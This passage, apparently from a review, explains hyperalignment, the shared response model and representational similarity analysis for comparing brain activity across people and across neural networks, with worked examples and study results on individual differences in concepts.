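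Haxby and colleagues used hyperalignment in 2011 to find each person's face-selective area, a patch of cortex that responds more to faces than to objects. Its position varies between people, so researchers normally locate it by showing each person faces and objects in the scanner. Haxby's team instead mapped everyone else's responses onto the person's brain and marked where responses to faces were stronger than responses to objects. The predicted areas closely matched those from the person's own scans. In later work described in the 2020 review, predicted and measured maps of face selectivity had local correlations above 0.80 in several visual areas.

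A map like this can only predict responses to things that somebody in the group has seen. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* (Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues, 2018) avoids this limit by adding a model of the film's content. Eighteen people watched about an hour of the nature documentary *Life*. The researchers labelled each shot with words such as "giraffe", "eating" and "grass", and turned each word into a list of 300 numbers that captures how people use it in text. For each participant, they mapped the other 17 people's responses onto that person's brain, averaged them, and fitted a regression that predicted the activity at each point on the cortex from the numbers for the words.

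They tested the predictions on a part of the film that they hadn't used for fitting. The model built from other people's data generally predicted a person's responses better than one built from that person's own data. Averaging across 17 people removes a lot of noise, which probably explains much of the advantage. But averaging by anatomy didn't work as well, because it blurred the differences between neighbouring points. Hyperalignment restored those differences.

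### The whole cortex

The 2011 method treats a region as one block, so any voxel in it can mix with any other. Applied to the whole cortex, it could mix a visual voxel with one at the front of the brain. In 2016, Guntupalli, Hanke and colleagues published a version that only mixes voxels that are close together. It covers the cortex with thousands of overlapping discs called searchlights, fits a rotation in each one, and adds the rotations up into one large table of weights for each person. In the 2018 study, which uses the same approach, the discs have a radius of 20 mm, and 98.7% of the weights in the table are zero. Voxels that are closer together share more discs, so they usually get more weight.

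Haxby and colleagues report that the 2016 version nearly doubled the correlation between different people's responses over the course of a film. Its accuracy on film segments was 13.7%, far below the 70.6% from 2011, but it used only about 100 neighbouring voxels at a time instead of 1,000 selected ones.

The whole-cortex version also made people's local representational geometries more alike. A rotation within one region can't do this, because it leaves the distances between a person's patterns unchanged. Those distances depend only on BB′, the table of dot products between the rows of B. Rotating B by R gives BRR′B′, which equals BB′ because RR′ is the identity matrix.

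Searchlights can change the geometry because they move information across a region's borders. Suppose Person B's voxel 1, which separates the dog from the cat, lies just outside the region we are studying. Person B's dog and cat then have the same pattern inside the region, and no rotation of the voxels there will separate them. A searchlight that overlaps the border can bring in information from voxel 1, and the distance between dog and cat goes from 0 back to 2.

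This seems to be common. In the 2018 study, the average correlation between one person's local geometry and everyone else's was 0.21 with anatomical matching and 0.32 after response hyperalignment, the 2016 method. Haxby and colleagues conclude that RSA on anatomically matched regions misses most of the fine structure that people share. These scores come from held-out parts of the film, so overfitting can't explain the increase. But the method selects what to bring into each region based on agreement with other people's data, so the result describes a region whose borders the method has partly redrawn.

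### Matching connections instead of responses

Connectivity hyperalignment, which Guntupalli and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't require people to see the same thing at the same time, as the methods described so far do. Each row of the table now stands for a target elsewhere in the brain, and each entry is the correlation over time between a voxel's activity and that target's. This correlation is called functional connectivity, although it doesn't require a direct physical connection. Guntupalli and colleagues used 3,852 targets from 1,284 small regions spread over the cortex. The rest of the method stays the same.

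Because the rows are brain regions, people only need to lie still in the scanner. Researchers still have to know which regions correspond, so the method doesn't solve the harder problem of matching two systems without any known correspondence.

Guntupalli and colleagues compared each voxel's connections in one person with the average of the other people's. Among 11 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, hyperalignment raised the mean correlation from 0.15 with anatomical matching to 0.67. Among 20 people at rest, the baseline was a stronger method that already used some functional data, and the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.66. Two resting sessions from the same person correlated at 0.64, so other people's data predicted someone's connections about as well as a 15-minute scan of that person did.

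Part of the gain could have come from noise reduction, since hyperalignment gives noisy voxels less weight. To check, the researchers applied the same kind of filtering but mapped each person to a different reference brain, which removed the noise without matching people to each other. The correlations were then 0.22 for the film and 0.41 at rest, so most of the improvement came from better matching. Hyperalignment also matched brains at a much finer scale. Moving 3 mm to a neighbouring point lowered the correlation during the film by only 0.005 with anatomical matching, but by 0.21 after hyperalignment.

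Matching people by their connections also helped match their responses to the film. Accuracy on film segments rose from 1.0% to 10.4%, not far below the 13.7% from response hyperalignment. Each method did better on the kind of data it was fitted to. Response hyperalignment gave slightly more similar geometries (0.32 against 0.31) but raised the correlation between people's connections only to 0.58.

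### Looser and stricter maps

Rotation is one of several kinds of map that could be used. A stricter method might only pair voxels one to one, and a looser one might allow any linear map, which can stretch and squash the space as well as rotate it. For the four-item example, the table gives the smallest total squared distance from Person A's patterns that each kind of map can achieve.

| | No map | One-to-one pairing | Rotation | Any linear map |
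|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person B | 80 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 80 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

One-to-one pairing is too strict for Person B, because it can't reverse the sign of a voxel. A linear map is so loose that it fits the network perfectly. It shrinks the network's large difference between dog and cat to a third of its size and triples the small difference between dog and car. That may be what we want for translating from the network to Person A, but the perfect fit hides that the network represents a dog as more similar to a car than to a cat.

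Ridge regression is a common looser method. It predicts each of one person's voxels from a weighted sum of the other person's, with a penalty λ on large weights:

minimise ‖BW − A‖² + λ‖W‖²

With λ = 4, Person B's dog and cat end up at (2.7, 0.5) and (2.7, −0.5). The distance between them halves, from 2 to 1, while the distance between dog and car falls by a tenth, from 6 to 5.4. Ridge regression shrinks weak differences the most, which helps if they are noise but hurts if they are real. Researchers often use it to reconstruct what people saw. *Through their eyes* uses it to align three people's brain activity with a fourth person's, based on up to 952 pictures that all four had seen. A program trained on the fourth person's activity can then reconstruct pictures from the other three people's activity. According to *MindAligner* (2025), another reconstruction system, MindEye2, also uses ridge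 regression to map different people's brain activity into a shared space.

Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of each person's voxels that correlate as highly as possible between people. Correlation ignores scale, so this method can also stretch the space. In the 2020 review, Haxby and colleagues report that relaxing the rotation constraint slightly toward canonical correlation improved classification, but that methods that mostly keep the geometry tend to work better on new data. Michalke (2025), in *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment*, compared how accurately several methods could classify words from brain activity as function words, such as "the", or content words. A multi-person version of canonical correlation analysis reached 63.8%, hyperalignment 61.1% and anatomical matching 50.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The small gap between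 the first two may not come from the type of transform, because Michalke brought new people into the shared space with linear regression for canonical correlation and with a rotation for hyperalignment.

Optimal transport is closer to one-to-one pairing. It spreads each voxel's signal over the other person's most similarly responding voxels, using weights that are zero or positive. Other methods keep rotation but add a preference for nearby voxels. Andreella and colleagues add a second table, F, to the one in the two-person formula, and decompose B′M + kF instead of B′M. The entries of F are 1 for voxels in the same place and fall towards 0 with distance, and k sets how much location counts. Adding F also gives the problem a unique solution. On film segments from *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* reported about twice the accuracy of anatomical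 matching alone.

The main benchmark of these methods is *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding* (Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues, 2021), which tested five methods on four public datasets by training a classifier on some people and testing it on others. Functional alignment generally improved accuracy. In the archived author manuscript, the shared response model did best within a single region, and optimal transport, fitted separately in each patch of cortex, did best over the whole brain.

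A newer comparison shows that alignment can also make decoding less accurate than anatomical matching. In *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026) introduced SpectralOT, an optimal transport method that matches points on the cortex by both their responses and their locations. They trained a classifier on one person to recognise 27 categories of objects and tested it on another person's aligned data. Average accuracy was 14.0% with SpectralOT, 12.1% with anatomical matching, 10.8% with an older optimal transport method (FUGW), and 7.5% with the method by Andreella and colleagues.

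This test had only three participants. It also gave location the same weight in every method, although FUGW had done better with a higher weight in another of the paper's experiments. In a test with 13 people, FUGW and SpectralOT both beat anatomical matching and did not differ significantly from each other. SpectralOT's clearest advantage is speed. It took 34 seconds on a task that took FUGW 17 minutes.

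Barbarant and colleagues also explain why the method by Andreella and colleagues did so badly. To handle the whole brain, the method first compresses each person's data to at most as many dimensions as there are shared items. This loses nothing from the items used for the fit. But with 40 shared items and thousands of points on the cortex, the map can carry at most 40 independent patterns from one brain to the other, and it drops any part of a new pattern that isn't a combination of those 40.

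## What does the shared response model keep, and what does it discard?

Hyperalignment normally gives the shared space one dimension for each voxel. *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2015) proposed the shared response model (SRM), which explains everyone's activity with a few common dimensions. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, k, and the model treats any activity they can't reproduce as error.

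Papers on SRM usually turn the response matrix on its side, so that each row is a voxel and each column is a moment or an item. If Xᵢ is person i's table in this layout, the model is

Xᵢ = WᵢS + Eᵢ

S is the shared response. It has k rows, and it is the same for everyone. Wᵢ is person i's own map, with one weight for each voxel on each shared dimension, and Eᵢ is the error. Fitting the model means finding the maps and the shared response that make the error smallest:

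minimise Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − WᵢS‖², where Wᵢ′Wᵢ = I

The condition on the right makes the columns of each map orthonormal, so each column has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. A map can therefore turn the shared response to fit a person's voxels but can't stretch it. If k equals the number of voxels, each map is a full rotation, which is why Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) treat hyperalignment as a special case of SRM in *A Searchlight Factor Model Approach for Locating Shared Information*.

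### Fitting the model in turns

SRM starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. One step keeps everyone's maps fixed and computes the best S for them, which is the average of the mapped data, (1/m) × Σᵢ Wᵢ′Xᵢ, where m is the number of people. The other step keeps S fixed and finds each person's map with the Procrustes method, by decomposing XᵢS′ and leaving out the stretch.

In the earlier four-item example with k = 1, each person's map is just two weights. If we start with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 for both people, Person A's weighted sums for the dog, cat, car and van are 2.6, 1, −1 and −2.6, and Person B's are 1.8, 3, −3 and −1.8. Averaging the two people's sums for each item gives an S of 2.2, 2, −2 and −2.2.

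To update the weights, we multiply each voxel's responses by S and add up the products. This gives 25.2 and 0.4 for Person A's voxels, and −0.4 and 25.2 for Person B's. We then scale each person's weights to length 1, which gives about (1.00, 0.02) for Person A and (−0.02, 1.00) for Person B. After a few more rounds, the weights settle at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and S settles at 3, 3, −3, −3.

Chen and colleagues also tried measuring the error in the shared space, as ‖Wᵢ′Xᵢ − S‖². This makes no difference when k equals the number of voxels. With fewer dimensions, it often produced a useless S, and in one test the accuracy on new data fell as the fit improved. This happens because the error is small whenever people's weighted sums agree, even if the sums account for hardly any of their activity. For example, if everyone had a voxel that never responded, putting all the weight on it would give perfect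 agreement, with every sum at zero.

### What one dimension leaves out

The squared responses in the two people's tables add up to 80, and with k = 1 the squared error is 8, so the model explains 90% of the variance. But it reconstructs Person A's responses to dog and cat as the same point, (3, 0). It keeps the difference between animals and vehicles but loses the difference between dogs and cats.

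Translation between people loses information in the same way. To predict Person B's pattern from Person A's, we multiply Person A's pattern by W_B W_A′, which maps it into the shared space and then into Person B's space. Person A's pattern for horse, (3, 0), still maps to (0, 3), as it did with the full rotation. But the pattern for dog, (3, 1), now also maps to (0, 3) instead of (−1, 3). Adding a second dimension to the shared space would fix all of this.

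The share of variance in the activity that a distinction accounts for is a poor guide to how much the distinction matters. For example, someone who is allergic to cats may care more about the missing 10% than about the rest.

But researchers sometimes choose k by variance. *Mapping Between fMRI Responses to Movies and their Natural Language Annotations* (2016) used 20 dimensions because 20 were enough to capture 90% of the variance in the original data. That rule would give k = 1 in our example.

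The alternative is to choose k by task performance. Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against k. Zhang and colleagues fitted separate models in small cubes of 125 voxels across the brain, tried six values of k from 10 to 125, and reported the most accurate one for each cube. The reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic because the same test was used to choose k and to measure accuracy. Choosing k by task performance ensures only that the model keeps the distinctions the task requires. For example, if the task were to tell animals from vehicles, k = 1 would get a perfect score.

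The best k isn't the number of concepts in a brain region, either, because it depends on the version of SRM. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that looks for statistically independent dimensions, and it reached nearly the same accuracy with fewer dimensions.

### Dimensions that only some people have

The dog–cat difference is weak in our example, but both people have it. A distinction that only a minority of people make can get lost even when k is large enough to include it.

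Suppose ten people have two voxels each. All ten separate animals from vehicles as Person A does, but only two respond differently to dogs and cats. In the other eight, the second voxel never responds. With k = 2, the model can represent both distinctions. But S is an average over all ten people, so it contains the dog–cat difference at a fifth of its strength. For the two people who make the distinction, the model shrinks the distance between dog and cat from 2 to 0.4. For the other eight, it predicts a distance of 0.4 where the true distance is 0. Collecting more data from the same ten people wouldn't help, because the error comes from averaging, not noise.

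Like hyperalignment, the model can also miss a distinction because none of the shared items required it. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) describes this limit for both methods.

One possible remedy is to tell the method which distinctions to keep. In *Supervised Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment*, Yousefnezhad, Selvitella and colleagues (2020) use category labels to build a space in which items from the same category are similar across people and items from different categories are not. They report up to 19% better performance than other hyperalignment methods on problems with several categories. However, somebody has to choose the labels in advance, and if they chose "animal" and "vehicle", the method would push the dog and the cat closer together.

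### Allowing for noise

The full version of SRM is probabilistic. It treats the shared response at each moment as a random draw from a normal distribution. It models each person's pattern as their map of that response plus an average pattern and some noise, both of which can differ between people. Chen and colleagues treat the shared response as random, but not the maps, because there is less data for estimating it. Each moment of the shared response is estimated from one pattern per person, while each person's map is estimated from their patterns across the whole film.

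The fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation, still works in turns. It estimates the shared response from the current maps and noise levels, then updates the maps and noise levels. With k = 1, the estimate at each moment works out as

s = (Σᵢ yᵢ/ρᵢ²) / (1/σ² + Σᵢ 1/ρᵢ²)

Here yᵢ is person i's response after mapping (with their average pattern removed), ρᵢ² is the variance of their noise, and σ² is the variance of the shared response. Suppose σ² is 9, and the noise variance is 1 for Person A and 4 for Person B. If their mapped responses to an item are 3 and 1, the plain average is 2, but the formula gives about 2.4. Person A's response gets four times the weight of Person B's because it is less noisy, and the 1/σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

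This version keeps the orthonormal maps, although Chen and colleagues see no general reason why the brain's main response patterns should be at right angles. They use the constraint because it makes the fit more robust and preserves the geometry of the responses over time. According to *Matrix-normal models for fMRI analysis* (2017), if the true maps aren't orthonormal, the constraint makes S rotate to compensate. That paper replaces the constraint with a looser one.

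### Films, stories and memories

Chen and colleagues tested SRM on four datasets.

| What people saw or heard | People | Length | Brain region |
|---|---|---|---|
| An episode of *Sherlock* | 16 | 66 minutes | Posterior medial cortex |
| *Raiders of the Lost Ark* | 10 | 110 minutes | Ventral temporal cortex |
| An audio version of *Forrest Gump* | 18 | 120 minutes | Planum temporale, a hearing area |
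| A spoken story | 40 | 15 minutes | Default mode network |

They first split the *Sherlock* viewers into two groups at random and compared the groups' average responses. With anatomical matching, the correlation was 0.26. Blurring the images raised it, as expected if people's fine patterns are misaligned. SRM with 813 dimensions, one for each voxel, did about as well as the heaviest blurring. With 50 dimensions, the correlation was 33% higher than with 813. Dropping dimensions helped here because much of what the model discarded was noise.

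The next test used film segments, as the 2011 hyperalignment study did, but was stricter because the test person had no part in creating the shared space. Chen and colleagues learned S from the other people's responses to one half of the film, kept it fixed, and used the test person's responses to the same half to find that person's map. They then used the map to locate 18-second segments in the other half. On all three films, SRM did better than anatomical matching, hyperalignment and two standard dimension-reduction methods. The non-probabilistic version of SRM came second.

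The maps from *Raiders of the Lost Ark* also worked on the same viewers' responses to still pictures. A classifier trained on other people's responses was slightly more accurate than one trained on the viewer's own. In *BrainIAK*, which describes free software that includes SRM, Kumar, Anderson and colleagues (2022) attribute such results partly to the small shared space, which filters out noise.

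SRM can also show how much of a shared response remains in memory. In one experiment, 17 people watched about 50 minutes of *Sherlock* in a scanner and then retold the plot aloud in their own words. The researchers fitted SRM to the film data from posterior medial cortex and used it to identify scenes across people. Their accuracy began to level off at around 15 dimensions for the film scenes and peaked at 12 for the retold scenes. Using nine people's data from this experiment, Zhang and colleagues also found that posterior medial cortex was especially informative about which scene a person was recalling.

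The memories may have more shared dimensions than these 12. SRM requires every column of data to mean the same thing for everyone, but people retell a story at their own pace, so the researchers could only look for dimensions already present during the film. In several regions, people's patterns while recalling a scene were more like other people's patterns while recalling it than like the patterns from watching it, which suggests that memory changes the patterns in a way that people share.

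### Two interpretations of one story

The spoken story in Chen and colleagues' fourth dataset had two possible interpretations. Before the scan, each half of the 40 listeners received background information favouring a different interpretation. Questionnaires afterwards showed that the two groups had understood the story equally well but interpreted it differently.

A classifier then predicted a listener's group from their brain activity, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

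| Data given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 72% |
| Part shared by all listeners (3 dimensions) | 54% |
| Original responses minus that shared part | 70% |
| Part shared within each group, after removing what all listeners share (10 dimensions) | 82% |

The response shared by all listeners contained almost no information about how a listener interpreted the story. That information was in the remainder, mixed with noise and individual quirks. To isolate it, Chen and colleagues subtracted the shared response and then fitted a second SRM with 100 dimensions to each group separately. Neither step improved accuracy on its own.

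So a researcher who keeps only S would conclude that the two groups represented the story in the same way, at least in this brain region. The researchers could recover the difference because they kept the remainder and knew which group each listener belonged to. If only one person interpreted the story differently, there would be no second group to average over, and separating that person's interpretation from noise would take many repeated measurements.

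### How the three methods fit together

RSA compares distances, while hyperalignment and SRM fit maps between systems. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proved that two systems have the same similarity matrix exactly when each is an orthogonal transformation of one shared representation, so the two approaches agree when the match is perfect.

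Let A and B be the two systems' tables, with one column for each item. Their similarity matrices, A′A and B′B, contain the dot products between items, which are correlations if every pattern is first centred and scaled to length 1. One direction of the proof resembles hyperalignment, where rotating a person's patterns left their dot products unchanged. If A = W_A S and B = W_B S, and W_A and W_B both have orthonormal columns, then A′A and B′B both equal S′S.

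For the other direction, suppose that A′A = B′B. We can write this common matrix as VD²V′, where V has orthonormal columns and D is a diagonal table of positive numbers. Now choose

S = DV′, W_A = AVD⁻¹, W_B = BVD⁻¹

The columns of W_A are orthonormal, because W_A′W_A = D⁻¹V′(A′A)VD⁻¹ = D⁻¹D²D⁻¹ = I. The map also reproduces the data, because W_A S = AVV′ = A. The same steps work for B. (Lu and colleagues assume that the numbers in D are all different, but this version of the proof doesn't need that.)

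In the four-item example, D contains 6 and 2. S is Person A's own table, with rows (3, 3, −3, −3) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Person B's map is the quarter turn.

The result also holds for Euclidean distances if we first subtract each voxel's average, because the distances then determine the dot products. So if the dissimilarity matrices are identical, hyperalignment has a solution with no residual, and so does SRM if k is large enough. Conversely, if either method has such a solution, the matrices are identical.

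A nearly perfect RSA score guarantees much less than a perfect one. When Person A's patterns are reconstructed from k = 1, the dog and the cat become the same point, yet the correlation between the original and reconstructed dissimilarity matrices is 0.998. The loss barely lowers the score because the distances between animals and vehicles dominate the correlation.

### Shared spaces for AI systems

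Lu and colleagues then tested whether artificial networks come close to this ideal. They trained 40 networks to classify small photographs, using one dataset with 10 categories and another with 100. For each dataset, they trained ten small convolutional networks and ten copies of ResNet18, a deeper design, each from a different random start. After training, they fitted SRM to one set of new images and tested it on another.

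In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the shared response explained 91% of the variance for 10 categories and 89% for 100. It explained less in the early layers and in ResNet18. Lu and colleagues suggest that the last layers agree because the networks have the same task. The output step can undo any rotation, so training doesn't favor any particular rotation. Early layers and larger networks may be able to represent the images in more ways.

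This was an early result, and it covers only networks with the same design and training data. The percentages also have the same weakness as the 90% in our example, because two similar categories could differ mostly in the part that the shared response leaves out.

More recent work covers models with different designs. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) gives each model one map into a shared space, as hyperalignment does for each person. A translation between two models then gives the same result whichever other models it passes through. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) builds a similar space with Procrustes transformations, padding the smaller models' representations with zeros so that all have the same number of dimensions. Researchers can then compare models item by item instead of using one overall score.

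*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) maps only the final layers of five language models into a shared 200-dimensional space. Accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across the 20 mappings from one model to another, and was lowest between Qwen and Mamba. The rotations that align the models use only the directions along which each model's activations vary most, so here too a weak distinction can be lost before alignment starts.

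*SharedSAE* (2026) looks for shared features that people can name. It trains a single sparse autoencoder on four language models together. The autoencoder breaks the models' activity down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For 88 of 90 features that the researchers picked out, one label fitted all four models. Strengthening the same feature also pushed every model towards the same concept. A shared autoencoder is built to find what the models have in common, so it's poorly suited to finding a concept that only one of them has. Even when a feature has the same label in all four models, they may use it differently when they predict the next word.

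## How far do people's own concepts differ?

Researchers mostly use hyperalignment and the shared response model to find what people have in common, but these methods can also show where people differ. They separate two kinds of difference that are mixed together in raw brain data. Two people may hold the same content in different codes, and a mapping removes that difference. They may also differ in the content itself, and then some mismatch remains after the best mapping. Haxby and colleagues compare the code to wording, since two sentences can mean the same thing in different words or languages.

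Persons A and B in the four-item example differ only in code, so the best rotation reduced the mismatch between them from 80 to 0. Person C, a vet, has the patterns (−3, 3), (3, 3), (−1, −3) and (1, −3) for the dog, cat, car and van. The vet's dog and cat are 6 apart, while Person A's are 2 apart. The best rotation reduces the vet's mismatch with Person A from 96 to 8, and the remaining 8 comes entirely from the dog and the cat.

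A linear map would hide most of this difference, as it hid the network's odd grouping of the dog with the car, and leave a mismatch of only 0.8. This is a good reason to use only rotations when looking for individual differences.

People's brains can also show lasting individual differences in how they represent the same content. In *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, people looked at familiar faces, places and objects in two scans several weeks apart. A program trained on one person's first scan identified the category correctly 65.5% of the time on that person's second scan, but only 42.2% of the time on other people's scans aligned by anatomy, where guessing would give 33%. Presumably everyone in the study could tell a face from a place, so most of this gap probably comes from differences in how each brain encodes the categories.

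### Smaller differences, but more reliable ones

No mapping removes the noise in real data, so researchers have to find the same differences again in new data to show that the mismatch left after alignment is more than noise. Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture*, did this with 20 people who watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They built the shared space from 11 other people's data, fitted a map for each of the 20 on the first half of the film, and measured differences on the second half.

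They analyzed one searchlight at a time, each with a radius of 9 mm. For each person, they joined the responses of every point in the searchlight over the third quarter of the film into one list. They then correlated the lists between every two people, which gave a 20-by-20 table they call an individual differences matrix. It works like the matrices in RSA, except that the rows and columns stand for people instead of items.

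The fourth quarter of the film gave a second matrix. Each matrix has one value for each of 190 pairs of people, and reliability is the correlation between the two sets of values. It is high if the people who resembled each other in one part of the film also did so in the other. Feilong and colleagues repeated this with functional connectivity and with representational geometry, and averaged the results over all searchlights.

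| What they compared between people | Reliability, matched by anatomy | Reliability, hyperaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the film | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Functional connectivity | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Representational geometry | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Responses, searchlight average only | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Responses, fine pattern only | 0.42 | 0.66 |

For responses to the film, reliability rose in 82% of searchlights. Hyperalignment made people look more alike, as intended, but the smaller differences that remained were more consistent. The last two rows show that nearly all the improvement came from the fine pattern, what remains after subtracting the searchlight's average response.

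Removing some differences between brains makes the remaining differences more reliable. Feilong and colleagues explain this by considering a single point at the same location in two brains. Suppose the point responds to faces in Ann's brain and to voices in Ben's. When characters in a film talk on screen, the two signals rise and fall together, so Ann and Ben look alike. When a narrator speaks over a landscape, they look different. With anatomical matching, how similar two people seem therefore depends partly on what is in the film. After hyperalignment, the researcher compares Ann's response to faces with Ben's response to faces, and the measured similarity changes less from scene to scene.

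The three measures also agreed better about who resembled whom. Between geometry and connectivity, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.42.

Reliable differences still needn't be differences in concepts. Both quarters of the film came from the same scanning session, so a person who was drowsy throughout might have had weak responses in both and looked unlike everybody else twice. Feilong and colleagues treat reliability as a precondition for linking brain differences to anything else, because it limits how high a correlation with another measure can go:

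highest possible correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If a behavioural test has a reliability of 0.8, the limit for responses to the film is 0.66 with anatomical matching and 0.74 after hyperalignment.

*The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* (Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby, 2021) linked people's brain connections to their intelligence. The study used brain scans from 876 people and combined their scores on ten cognitive tests into one measure of general intelligence. For each of 360 brain regions, a model fitted to people from other families predicted a person's score from that region's connections.

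Fine-grained connections, measured point by point after hyperalignment, accounted for 27.3% of the variance in scores in an average region. Average connections between whole regions accounted for 14.9%. Fine-grained connections without hyperalignment accounted for 17.6%, so both the detail and the alignment mattered. People were doing tasks during these scans, so some of the effect could reflect how well they did them. But fine-grained connections also accounted for more of the variance when people were resting, at 19.8% compared with 8.1% for average connections.

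So the fine patterns on which people differ are related to intelligence scores, which are measured outside the scanner. But these scores don't measure people's concepts, since two people with the same score can disagree completely about what counts as fair.

### One person's brain and the same person's judgments

A closer test is whether someone's brain activity predicts which things that person finds similar. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people on two days while they looked at pictures of objects. Some objects were unfamiliar, while the others were personally meaningful and, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do you see what I see* (2014), came from photographs of the participants' own lives.

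The researchers used RSA to compare people. In both early visual cortex and human IT cortex, each person's geometry was stable across the two days and differed from everyone else's. Early visual cortex mostly responds to simple features such as edges, so a personal geometry there probably has little to do with what an object means to someone.

The evidence from IT cortex is stronger because it includes behaviour. Participants judged how dissimilar the objects were, and the geometry in IT cortex predicted these judgments. For the personally meaningful objects, it also predicted what was unique to each person's judgments. This suggests that personal experience changes how people represent particular things, and that fMRI can detect some of the change. But keepsakes are an extreme case, so the result doesn't show that people's representations of hammers in general are equally personal.

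*Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* applied a similar test to pictures of objects from the same category. The researchers correlated each person's brain distances with that person's own similarity judgments and with other people's. In two areas deep in the temporal lobe, the distances matched the person's own judgments better than other people's.

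The same project measured how stable the judgments are. A separate group of 30 people judged pictures from ten categories twice, about a week apart. On average, a person's judgments in one session correlated at 0.84 with their own in the other session, and at 0.68 with the average of everybody else's. A single session from the same person was therefore a better predictor than the average of 29 other people, even though that average contains much less noise.

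These two numbers give a rough estimate of how much of a person's judgment is personal. Noise limits one session's correlation with a noise-free average to about √0.84, or 0.92. Without that noise, the correlation with the group would be about 0.68 / 0.92 = 0.74. Squaring this gives 0.55, so the group average accounts for a little over half of the stable variation in one person's judgments, and the rest is that person's own. This estimate applies to fine visual comparisons, such as which of several similar objects look most alike. People probably agree much more on coarse comparisons, such as whether a chair is more like a stool or a horse.

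### Concrete and abstract words

Agreement also depends on the kind of word. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared 20 adults on 90 words, using both their ratings of how the words relate to each other and the brain activity that each word produced. People differed more on words that were more abstract.

One likely reason is that experience with concrete things corrects people's concepts of them. Someone with an odd idea of a hammer will discover the mistake when they use one, but nothing similar corrects an odd idea of justice. Some theories don't predict this result, because they ground abstract concepts in emotions and social life, which people also have in common.

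Part of the difference between people may come from variation within each person. Musz and Thompson-Schill (2015) found that the same person also responds less consistently to abstract words. If a person's response to "justice" changes from one occasion to the next, it will differ from other people's responses even if everyone has the same range of meanings in mind.

This may also explain a result that seems to point the other way. In *Neural representations of concrete concepts enable identification of individuals*, people listened to stories, and their responses to concrete concepts made them identifiable. Identifying someone requires a pattern that differs from other people's and stays the same over time. Suppose that patterns for concrete words correlate at 0.8 within a person and 0.6 between people, and patterns for abstract words at 0.4 and 0.35. People then differ more on abstract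 words, but concrete words are better for telling them apart. Researchers should check how consistent each person's responses are before concluding that a disagreement between people reflects a difference in concepts.

### Measuring variation in meaning

Psychologists have long known that people disagree about what defines a category and which things belong in it. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) reviews this work, including a 2023 study by Marti and colleagues on how people are largely unaware of such differences. In conversation, people who assume they mean the same thing have no reason to check.

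Durstewitz proposes a way to measure the variation from short written answers. Everybody responds to the same word, for example with the first words that come to mind. A language model trained to place similar sentences close together turns each answer into a list of numbers. For two people's answers to the same word, the distance is

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the distance runs from 0 to 1. The sharedness of a concept is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of people. The same distances can show, for example, whether people of different ages mean different things by "freedom", or whether judges understand "punishment" differently from the public.

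This is much cheaper than fMRI, but an answer is only indirect evidence of a concept. Two people with the same concept of a dog might write "bark" and "walk", and one person might write either on different days. Asking people twice would show how much their answers vary by chance. A harder problem is that the language model assigns the same numbers to "equal" no matter who writes it. The method therefore measures differences in what people mean by "fair" by assuming that they mean the same thing by the words they use to explain it. Critics of conceptual role theory make a similar complaint about counting shared inferences.

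Longer answers and whole stories give people more chances to show what they mean. In *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings*, listeners produced lists of words for short segments of a story. The similarity between two people's lists, averaged over the whole story, ranged smoothly from very high to quite low. Because this is an average, listeners could still have split into clear groups over a single word.

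Brain data can also help show what the differences consist of. *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant, 2025) proposes a framework for this. According to *Open reviews* (2025), people listened to about two hours of spoken stories, and the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each person's brain activity from features of word meaning. The regression weights show which kinds of meaning drive activity in that person's brain. They could show, for example, that Ann and Carol differ mostly on words about family, whereas an individual differences matrix shows only that Ann is more like Ben than like Carol. The Gallant Lab reports robust differences that reflect each person's cognitive traits.

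### When an average is a fair target

Studies that compare AI systems with "human concepts" often use an average over many people. Whether that is fair depends on how individuals' concepts vary around the average.

Suppose half of a group thinks of a tomato as a fruit and places it at a distance of 2 from an apple and 8 from a carrot. The other half thinks of it as a vegetable and does the reverse. In the group's average matrix, the tomato is at a distance of 5 from both. That matrix would score at the upper limit of the noise ceiling, even though it matches no one's view.

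A sharedness score would indicate the problem but not its form, such as whether people fall into camps or all differ from each other. For example, four people might form two camps of two, with a cosine similarity of 1 within each camp and 0.1 between them. Another four might all differ equally, with a similarity of 0.4 for every pair. Sharedness is 0.7 in both groups, and in both the group average has a similarity of 0.74 to each member. But two averages, one for each camp, fit everyone in the first group perfectly. In the second group, averaging within pairs raises the similarity only to 0.84, and a perfect fit requires four targets, one for each person.

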